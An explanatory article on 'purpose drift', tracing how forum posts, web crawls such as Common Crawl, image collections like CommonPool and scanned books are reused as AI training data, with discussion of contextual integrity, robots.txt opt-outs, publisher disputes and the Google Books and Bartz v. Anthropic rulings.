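# Purpose drift: how data gathered for earlier services is reused to train AI models

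## What purpose drift is and how it happens

Purpose drift is the use of data for a purpose that nobody had set, stated or expected when the data was collected. AI training now accounts for much of it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people for other reasons, such as answering a question or selling a bicycle. Photographs, voice recordings and medical scans have also been used to train models that handle images, speech and brain signals.

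Purpose drift can happen without a data breach. An organization may have every right to hold the data, and its security may be perfect, but it puts the data to a new use. A company can even announce that use in advance. In a breach, by contrast, security fails and data reach people who had no authority to see them, as when a hacker steals a password file.

Purpose drift is different from copyright infringement, which often harms different people, though the same text can involve both. Copyright protects the wording of a text or the composition of a photograph, and it belongs to whoever made the work or acquired the rights. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, whoever wrote it down. Someone who sells pirated copies of a novel infringes copyright without giving the novel a new purpose, while a company with a valid copyright license to a set of medical letters can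 still use them in a way the patients never expected. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which tells AI developers how to describe their training material to the public, lists holders of intellectual property separately from people whose personal data the material contains.

### A forum reply, 2012 to 2026

In an invented but ordinary case from 2012, a mother on a parenting forum reads a question from a stranger whose small son has started using an asthma inhaler. She replies that her own daughter hated the mask until they practiced on a teddy bear, and that the hospital in their town runs a good evening clinic. She chooses to post, but the forum's owner has already made most of the other decisions. Anyone can read the threads without logging in, the database keeps them indefinitely, and the terms of use give the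 owner certain rights over what members write.

Later, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the thread. The crawler's operator chooses which sites to visit, whether to respect a site's request not to be crawled, and who may have the copies. According to *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, developers run their own crawlers and also use ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

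A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so a team next filters it into a corpus, a large body of text, images or other material assembled for machine processing. The team writes rules that drop pages in the wrong language, delete near-copies and score the remaining pages for quality. The mother's reply stays in because it is clear English prose. The rules run over billions of pages, so nobody on the team reads it, and the corpus might not include the stranger's question she was answering.

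A small academic project shows these stages with real forum posts. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what worries people about AI in medicine. The researchers used a third-party archive to collect about 5.8 million posts and comments, from some 1.5 million accounts, in 14 medical communities on the discussion site Reddit. They narrowed the collection to 11,981 threads with a list of 208 keywords and labeled 1,400 posts by hand. They used 70% of the labeled posts to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and the rest to tune and test it. The result was a research classifier rather than a chatbot, but posts that people had written to discuss symptoms or their jobs still became training examples. About 13% of the posts in the final analysis were about the training of medical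 models.

A developer mixes the corpus containing the mother's reply with others, choosing which to include, in what proportions and how many times to repeat each. The developer then starts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The software feeds in the opening words of her reply, and the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow. The software compares those probabilities with what she actually wrote and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the true continuation more likely. It then does the same for the next fragment. The calculation uses her reply only as a sample of how English sentences continue and takes no account of her intention to help someone.

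Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text, which falls short of answering questions. Post-training covers the later stages, in which the developer uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape the pretrained model's behavior and decides what a good answer looks like, including how careful to be about medicine. In 2026 a father asks the finished chatbot how to get a toddler to accept an inhaler mask, and the answer mentions a teddy bear. That tip may come partly from the reply from 2012, or from forty other pages that contain it, but normally nobody can tell.

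The mother made one decision, fourteen years earlier. The people who came after her made decisions about a website, a crawl, a set of filtering rules and a mixture of corpora, but never about her reply in particular. That makes it hard to find a moment when anyone could have asked her.

### Three routes into a corpus

Even without a crawl, the forum's owner could train a model on the reply or sell the archive to a developer.

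The first route stays inside one company and uses what lawyers call first-party data, personal data that an organization collected directly from the people it concerns. The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* classifies the sources that developers use. Its summary, reprinted by Price (2025) in *Policy Paper*, mentions social media platforms that draw on user data from across their whole range of products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the disclosure rules says that developers must state whether they trained a model on data from users of any of their services, including their own chatbots. The company that promised the original purpose also picks the new one, and it can usually amend the promise. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, noted that companies reserve the right to change their privacy policies at will and announce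 changes in the policy itself, so a conscientious user would have to keep rereading it.

In the second route, an outsider copies public pages. *The AI data scraping challenge* defines data scraping as the use of crawlers or other means to obtain data from third-party websites or social media. Personal data obtained from another source are called third-party data, so a forum reply is first-party data for the forum but third-party data for the outsider who scrapes it. The outsider can scrape the pages without the agreement of the writer or the website, and often without either knowing. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) observes that Common Crawl and the image collection LAION-5B rely on scraping, frequently without explicit consent or compensation. Scrapers usually defend the practice by saying that the pages were public. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of one scraped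 dataset, proposes that American states rule out this defense in their privacy laws by barring anyone from presuming that model training, profiling or unrelated commercial reuse fits the original context unless the person has specifically consented.

The third route is a handover, in which the holder of an archive sells it, licenses it or releases it for free. Privacy International cites Reddit's licensing deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who train general-purpose models on brain recordings that researchers gathered decades ago for clinical studies and later made public.

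The OECD paper groups scraping and open data together as non-commercial ways of getting data from third parties. For purpose drift, it makes more sense to separate them, because when data is handed over, someone responsible for the archive has agreed to it, though that is rarely the person who wrote the material. The European Commission asks for less detail about licensed data than about scraped data, reasoning that the rightsholders are parties to the license. This is reasonable for a novelist and a publisher, but with a forum, the website's owner may be the one who signs, and the members learn of the deal from the news, if at all. The OECD paper also lists voluntary donations, which people make to improve training data. These involve no drift as long as the recipient uses the data as agreed.

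### Contextual integrity and function creep

If anyone could read the mother's reply in 2012, what has she lost? The most influential answer comes from the privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) discusses surveillance cameras and shoppers' loyalty cards, which older theories struggled with because the people concerned were already in public. Nissenbaum proposed that the gathering and spreading of information should fit the context in which people share it and follow that context's norms of distribution. In her 2011 example, patients accept that a doctor will pass their details to a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor sold the same details to a marketing company.

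*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On this view, privacy has little to do with secrecy. The paper describes any flow by five parameters. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Filling in all five for the forum reply shows how much has changed, even though the words are identical.

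| Parameter | On the forum, 2012 | In a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The mother and her daughter | The same two people |
| Sender | The mother | A crawler's operator, or the forum's owner |
| Recipient | A worried parent and other readers | An AI developer |
| Information type | A parent's experience of childhood asthma | The same experience, handled as a sample of English |
| Transmission principle | Offered freely, among people who might return the favor | Copied in bulk, under a license or under no agreement |

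Nissenbaum uses the same comparison against the argument that "public is public". Court records contain the same facts on the web as on paper in a courthouse, but they reach different people under different conditions. Similarly, when a street has a video camera, passers-by can no longer see who is looking at them.

The theory has no presumption against sharing, so a changed flow of information isn't automatically wrongful. Nissenbaum now puts more weight on the aims and values that define each context. A developer could therefore argue that a parenting forum exists so that parents can get help, and that a chatbot which calms a frightened father serves that aim. A critic could reply that the model also writes advertisements and computer code, and that parents are no longer helping each other. The two sides can use the theory to identify what they disagree about, but it is less clear whether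 it can settle the disagreement. Norms are often disputed where habits change fast, and in 2012 forum users hardly had a norm about language models.

*The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that the theory may now be dominant among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, complain that research on language models uses the theory's name while neglecting its basic tenets. Nissenbaum herself admits that the theory has a gap, because mouse clicks and bare location coordinates appear to have no meaning when a device records them, and so no norm attaches to them, whatever an analyst later infers.

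An older term, function creep, focuses on the system. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Koops notes that scholars had used the term for years without feeling any need to define it, because everyone understood it to mean a system gradually doing more than its makers built it for. Under Koops's definition, the growth only looks gradual, and at some point the system becomes a different kind of thing. People who use the pejorative word "creep" are demanding debate about that change. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* describes a typical case, a plan to give police access to a European database of asylum seekers' fingerprints.

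In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz criticizes Koops for treating creep as an exception, arguing that it is how algorithmic systems normally operate. For example, a gate that checks which workers may enter a site can soon be used to record attendance, and then to check whether workers wear face masks. Repurposing is not always harmful. Kornweitz cites researchers who exposed racial bias in a hospital's risk-scoring system by using it in a way its makers had not intended.

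The forum fits neither account of creep well. Its software may still just display threads in 2026, as it did in 2012. The data now serve a new function elsewhere, which a person watching only the forum would not notice.

### When the developer cannot name the purpose

This account of purpose drift assumes that somebody can say what the new purpose is, and so does European law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes, a principle known as purpose limitation. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that machine learning fits badly with this principle because it is meant to find patterns that nobody anticipated. Legislators kept the principle even though big data enthusiasts wanted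 it abolished.

Older AI systems were less prone to purpose drift because each was trained for one task. As Hanley and colleagues explain, a developer who wanted to detect epileptic seizures labeled stretches of brain recording "seizure" or "non-seizure" and trained a model on them. A brain foundation model instead learns from unlabeled recordings by predicting a short hidden stretch from what comes before and after it. Developers can then adapt it to specific uses with little extra effort. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to adapt to detecting early Alzheimer's disease. The patients' recordings had already been used in pretraining by then, so they can end up serving a purpose that nobody had in mind at the hospital, or even during pretraining.

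*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models with earlier systems, which each had a fixed context, so the developer could choose privacy protections to suit it. One chatbot now corrects grammar for one person and gives sensitive medical guidance to the next. The paper focuses mainly on what users type into chatbots, but the contrast applies to training data as well.

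The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepts that the developer of a general-purpose system cannot list every future application. A company that photographs train passengers to measure crowding can state that purpose, but a general-purpose developer must name the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. For example, the developer could specify a large language model that can answer questions, write letters and code, and translate, summarize and classify text, but "development of a generative AI model" would not be enough.

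The compromise is workable and rules out the vaguest statements of purpose. That matters because companies prefer broad purposes. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) cites "improving services" as a typical example. But the list that passes describes what the model can do and gives little indication of what anyone will do with it. The mother from 2012 could read every word and still not know whether her advice would end up in a medical product, a children's toy or an insurer's call center. A well-drafted purpose for the corpus also doesn't show that it is close enough to the purpose for which the forum first collected her reply. The GDPR leaves that question to a separate compatibility test.

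## Web crawls made for search and research

Until a few years ago, most public web pages were first copied for search. Knowing this helps in judging whether AI training is close to that original purpose.

A search engine's crawler starts with a list of addresses. It requests each page, saves what the server sends back, and adds any new links it finds to the list. A short list can grow until the crawler has explored a large part of the internet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The search company uses the saved copies to build an index of which words appear on which pages, and looks up each query in it.

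This copying used up websites' bandwidth, and much of the text was under copyright. Site owners mostly accepted it because search engines sent them visitors, who looked at advertisements, bought things or joined their forums. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) describe this as a bargain in which creators supplied content in return for acknowledgement and traffic from platforms. They argue that it has broken down, most acutely in generative AI.

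Even search now seems to send fewer visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol, cites as evidence a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on about 8% of the pages that had an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Pew identified the summaries by running the queries again later, so some people may have seen something different. Questions that a summary can answer might have drawn fewer clicks anyway. Training by itself sends no visitors. A chatbot can look up pages and link to them, but what the model learned in pretraining comes without a source.

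### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz, who had sold an advertising company to Google and then worked there, left in 2007 and founded the nonprofit Common Crawl to give everyone else the kind of web data that Google had. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes his worry that Google could become a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl (2011) said he wanted a truly open web. In *Announcing Common Crawl*, board member Spivack described the result as the first open, nonprofit search index, with five billion pages. *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) reported that the organization hoped its free copy of the web would inspire new research or online services.

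The archive has never held the whole web. It doesn't even hold whole websites, because Common Crawl samples pages from each one, partly to stay within fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Baack explains how it chooses. Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a crawler can reach a domain by following links. The score of a domain x is

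H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. If ten domains link directly to a forum and twenty more reach it in two steps, the forum scores 10 × 1 + 20 × ½ = 20. A higher score makes a domain likelier to enter the crawl and raises the number of its pages that Common Crawl copies. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the size of a recent crawl as 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains.

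Common Crawl's staff fight spam but otherwise do little to clean up the archive. They deliberately leave in hate speech, for example, because a researcher may want to measure it. For most of the archive's existence, the majority of its users were researchers in various fields, including language technology. Demand for text grew after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

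In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, the model from which it later developed ChatGPT. Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in its training data. News reports often give the figure as 60%, which is Common Crawl's share of the tokens GPT-3 processed during training. That share was lower because OpenAI drew on its smaller collections more often than their size alone would warrant.

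Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher because some developers disclosed nothing. BigScience, an international project to build an open language model, included Common Crawl partly because omitting it would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

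The archive's own purpose may not have drifted. Elbaz wanted small companies to build products on the archive, so commercial use was part of the plan, and the lack of curation left the range of uses open. But many website owners let Common Crawl copy their pages just as they let search engines do so, and in 2012 they had no reason to think about language models.

### From raw crawl to training corpus

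Developers filter the raw archive before training on it. Many have used C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The researchers started with Common Crawl's plain-text files, from which software had already stripped the web code. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which removed most menus and buttons, and dropped very short pages. They also dropped any page that contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or a word from a list of obscene terms. They then used a language detector to discard pages that were probably not in English. If any run of three sentences occurred more than once, they kept only one copy.

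The result was about 750 gigabytes of text from nearly 16 million domains. The rules were crude. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that filtering with a list of obscene terms had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

The AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb2 in December 2024 and described it in a paper in 2025. The dataset contains about five billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, drawn from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from 2013. Hugging Face extracted the text itself from the original web code, using a tool that tries to find the main text of each page. It then identified the language of the text and adjusted the quality filters to suit it, because a word-length rule that works for English can remove good German text.

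They removed duplicates with MinHash, which finds near-copies without comparing every pair of documents in full. The software breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words, converts every sequence into a number with a fixed scrambling rule, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the overlap between their sets of sequences, A and B, which is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Repeating this with many scrambling rules gives a good estimate of the overlap.

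Hugging Face also recorded how many copies of each document it had removed. It used those counts, along with measures of quality, to decide which documents to repeat in the training mix. Whether other websites repost a forum reply can therefore affect how often a model trains on it.

### Résumés and passports in CommonPool

Image collections go through similar steps. DataComp CommonPool, which academic researchers released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion images with captions, taken from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. The captions are alt text, which website owners write to describe images for people who can't see them, so they too are being reused for a new purpose. The curators filtered out sexual and toxic material and ran software to locate faces, which the download tool blurs by default. They distribute only a list of links and captions, and each user's computer fetches the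 images again from the original websites.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports an audit of a random 0.1% of the collection, 12.8 million samples, which the researchers downloaded in April 2025. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. Software flagged images and captions that might contain personal details, and the researchers then checked flagged samples by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licenses, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's. They give no total for these documents, but they did count résumés:

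| Stage of the search | Documents |
|---|---|
| Samples whose text matched words such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,770 |
| Images that the researchers could still download | 3,634 |
| Legible documents that weren't obviously fake | 805 |
| Documents matched to a real person through at least three details online | 168 |

From the 168 documents, the researchers estimate with 95% confidence that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés and cover letters of identifiable people. They treat this as a lower bound because keyword searches miss some résumés and some people have no public profile. Some résumés disclosed a disability, the result of a background check or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The researchers also estimate that the face-blurring software missed at least 100 million faces.

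People write résumés for employers. Some applicants had probably posted theirs openly, but copies of 20 of the 168 also appeared on image-hosting sites, where the applicants may not have put them. CommonPool's curators said they intended the collection for academic research, but they released the list of links under a license that allows commercial use. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets more than two million times by the time of the audit. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has trained a commercial model on these documents.

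### Why robots.txt cannot rule out training

Since the mid-1990s, website owners have been able to ask crawlers to stay away by using a plain text file called robots.txt. Each entry names a crawler, such as Google's Googlebot, Common Crawl's CCBot or OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that the file isn't legally enforceable, though all the major search engines respect it.

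The robots.txt format has a field for the crawler's name but none for its purpose. Owners who want their sites indexed for search but not used for training have to block training crawlers by name, which works only if a company uses separate crawlers for the two purposes. They can block OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data. Blocking Common Crawl's CCBot, however, affects linguists as well as AI developers, because both use the same archive. Owners also get the names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic didn't recognize as its crawlers, but didn't block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. Members of a forum can't edit its robots.txt file at all.

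Google has partly separated search from AI training. Since September 2023, a site has been able to use a Google-Extended entry in robots.txt to opt out of having its pages used to train the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot and developer services. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, so Googlebot still fetches the pages, and the site keeps its place in the search results.

Google counts AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as part of search, so Google-Extended doesn't cover them. When Google rolled them out widely in 2024, a publisher could keep its text out of them only by also restricting the text that Google showed in ordinary results, or by leaving search.

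Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in May 2025 in the trial over remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly. According to an internal document shown in court, Google had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in a set of training data because publishers had opted out. A government lawyer asked whether Google's search division could still train on the opted-out material once it had the Gemini model. Collins agreed that it could, for use in search.

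Competition authorities have since taken up the problem. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the authority set rules specifically for the company. In January 2026, it proposed a rule that would let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews and the training of AI models outside search, while still appearing in ordinary search results. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for its AI search features without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to search. These measures could restore some of the site owners' bargaining power, but they don't give the people who wrote on those sites a say in how their writing is used.

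### How many sites refuse

The first large study of how such refusals spread was *Consent in Crisis*, from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data. Longpre and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora made from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each corpus, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 chosen at random from the roughly ten million domains common to all three. They then used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to retrieve monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

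In these figures, a token is restricted if its domain completely blocked at least one crawler run by a listed AI developer or web archive. The restricted share of tokens in the full corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

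These figures overstate what any one developer would have lost. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites with 9.8% opted out through Google's AI control and sites with 1.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Many owners evidently still wanted to appear in search but objected to AI use. Terms of service were stricter, restricting about 45% of C4, but most crawlers don't read them, and they often conflicted with the sites' crawler rules. C4 dates from 2019, so the restrictions came years after the pages were copied.

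More recent counts mostly measure websites rather than tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most popular sites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. Fewer sites blocked crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question, with 6.5% blocking OpenAI's. More than 14% of news and politics sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites, which presumably want chatbots to mention their products. Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* cites a count of 100 news sites in which 79% blocked at least one training crawler.

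Crawlers' compliance with robots.txt is less certain. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots use false names. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a finding that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its official crawler. That case concerned answering questions rather than training, but site owners can't use robots.txt to stop a crawler that hides its name. Some publishers are therefore turning to contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that they have added "search-only" contracts to their website terms and plan to sue AI companies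 that don't pay.

### The dispute over old copies

A new line in robots.txt doesn't affect pages that Common Crawl has already archived, so site owners must ask Common Crawl to remove them. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers were still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. It also reported that the archive contained paywalled articles.

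Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that the organization had lied to publishers or that its crawler goes behind paywalls. Both sides may be right about the paywalls. Some news sites send the whole article and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it. *The Atlantic* explained that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code.

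Skrenta's account of removal partly supports the publishers. Common Crawl can't edit its archive files without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the publishers' pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Developers who have the old files still have the articles. Skrenta acknowledged that a search with no results doesn't prove deletion.

The publishers hardened their position in 2026. In a letter dated April 29, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request and to ban the use of its archive for AI. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out. The Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* accuses the organization of "straying from its original purpose"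 to enrich AI companies. The founders' statements don't really support this accusation, since they invited businesses from the start. A ban on all AI use would also exclude academic groups that study language with the same tools. The publishers have a stronger case when they say they never agreed to the use of their content.

In June a second trade group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), the group argued that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime" and said that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed removals but later cited technical costs. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but told a Common Crawl forum that the organization was helping to develop standards for expressing how others may use content. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to Common Crawl.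 Skrenta says such gifts cover a small fraction of its costs and give donors no control over what it collects.

A similar dispute has started over a commercial search index. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data.

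Archives with no AI product of their own are losing access too. Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, counted more than 340 American local news sites that now limit what the Internet Archive can preserve, according to Techdirt's *Internet archive stories*. Nieman Lab had already reported in January 2026 that major publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, were blocking the archive because they feared AI companies would scrape its copies. As a result, historians lose a record of local news, and researchers will have fewer old pages to help them work out when a site changed its rules.

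## Digitized books and newspapers

Google's Library Project, which began in 2004, scanned books under contracts with libraries rather than authors. The participants came to include Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the University of Michigan. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), each library chose books from its collection and sent them to Google, which photographed the pages, converted the images into machine-readable text and indexed the words. By 2015 Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them nonfiction and out of print.

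In a petition to the Supreme Court, the Authors Guild (2015), a writers' organization, said that Google had compensated the libraries with digital copies. Many of the libraries pooled their copies in HathiTrust, a shared digital library. HathiTrust let readers search the full text without showing them any of it, gave complete texts to people whose disabilities prevent them from reading print, and kept backups in case the paper books went missing.

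Google promised the public a "comprehensive, searchable, virtual card catalog of all books in all languages", and publishers now quote that promise against it in Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). A Google Books search for a word lists the books that contain it. For a book under copyright, Google also shows up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page. It permanently blocks one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It shows no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all the reader wants.

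The scans had a statistical use from early on. Google's Ngram tool counts how often a word or phrase appears in books from each period, so historians can see when Americans stopped writing "the United States are". Like pretraining, this treats books as samples of language, but the tool only reports word usage and doesn't generate text.

### Authors Guild v. Google

Google didn't ask authors before scanning their books, though from 2005 it let rights holders remove a book from snippet view with an online form. Authors sued that year. The two sides negotiated a settlement that would have let Google use the scans much more widely in return for payments, but a judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to the many authors who had no part in the negotiations.

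The case then depended on fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the new use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, they consider whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

The Second Circuit ruled for Google, finding that a search index has a highly transformative purpose because it provides information about books. Snippets add to that information by showing how a word is used. For example, a reader looking for books on Einstein's theories can skip one in which Einstein is the author's cat. Google had to copy whole books because a partial index can't reliably show whether a word appears in a book. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks running searches and recovered less than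 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces. As the US Copyright Office notes in its summary of the case, the judges accepted that search might cost authors some sales. But they thought the snippets too disjointed to replace a book.

They also based their ruling on how Google Books worked at the time, and wrote that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

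The libraries also made promises. Michigan's contract required the university to use robots.txt and other measures against bulk downloading, and to make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from taking its scans for commercial purposes. In the passage the judges quoted, Google promised only to follow copyright law. The authors feared that libraries might let others misuse their copies, but the judges dismissed this fear as speculation.

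### Harvard's scans become a corpus

In 2025 Harvard released many of its Google scans as training data. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe in *Institutional Books 1.0* how they turned the collection into a corpus. Google's records listed 1,075,899 Harvard volumes. The team downloaded 1,004,977 of them through Google's interface for partner libraries, which took at least 15 days. They suspect that Google never scanned some of the rest.

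Google had already run optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. The individual words were mostly right, but OCR follows the layout of the printed page. It splits words at the end of a line, inserts page numbers and running heads into the middle of sentences, and scrambles tables.

To repair this, the researchers had Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, label about 235,000 lines as headings, page numbers, pieces of paragraphs and so on. They trained a much smaller model on 90% of these labels, and its labels matched Phi-4's on 71% of the remaining lines. They then combined its predictions with rules about position and punctuation to rejoin broken sentences and remove clutter across 859,999 volumes in the five most common languages. The repair reduced the number of mainly English volumes with "sentences" averaging at least 500 characters, a sign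 of broken text, from 3,001 to 480. The small model still missed most page numbers and running heads, and the cleaning deleted a little text, so the team published both the original and cleaned versions.

The team checked each volume against HathiTrust's copyright database and released the 983,004 that had usable text and no known copyright, a total of 242 billion tokens. Users had to accept a noncommercial license and give contact details to get the text, and the team held back the page images at first. These terms were stricter than copyright required. The team said a little friction would help it build relationships with users.

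Reusing the scans was purpose drift, because Harvard had supplied the books for a search index. But the library that owns the books took part in the decision, and the documentation is thorough. At least 60% of the full collection also dates from 1820 to 1920, so few of the people it mentions can still be alive.

Scanned newspapers have been reused in the same way. The Library of Congress put its *Chronicling America* collection online so that people could search and read old American papers. In 2023, Melissa Dell and colleagues ran nearly 20 million of its page scans through software that separates articles from captions and advertisements, which ordinary OCR jumbles together. They suggested using the resulting dataset, *American Stories*, for pretraining. Some researchers now train models on historical text alone. The collection runs to 1963, so children named in its later birth notices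 may well still be alive.

### Books that Anthropic bought and books it pirated

Developers also want recent books, most of which are under copyright. In February 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey's team bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis.

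Three authors sued in 2024. In the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup considered each use of the books separately and reached three different results:

| What Anthropic did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on the books | Fair use | The model learns from them to write new text, and the authors didn't allege that Claude gave users copies |
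| Scanned books it had bought | Fair use | One searchable digital copy replaced one paper copy, and Anthropic didn't share it |
| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair use | The downloads replaced purchases, and Anthropic kept even books it had decided not to train on |

On training, Alsup relied partly on software that filtered Claude's answers, which he compared to Google's limits on snippets. The authors argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The authors also said that Anthropic had deprived them of license fees for training, but in Alsup's view the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to that market.

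Anthropic argued that its library of pirated books was justified because the books would eventually be used for training. Judge Alsup ruled that a good eventual use did not excuse every copy made along the way. By the same reasoning, when someone makes copies for one lawful purpose and later finds another, each new use needs its own justification.

The parties settled before a trial over the pirated copies. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Alsup had retired by then. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the new judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, and calls the settlement the largest known in an American copyright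 case. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

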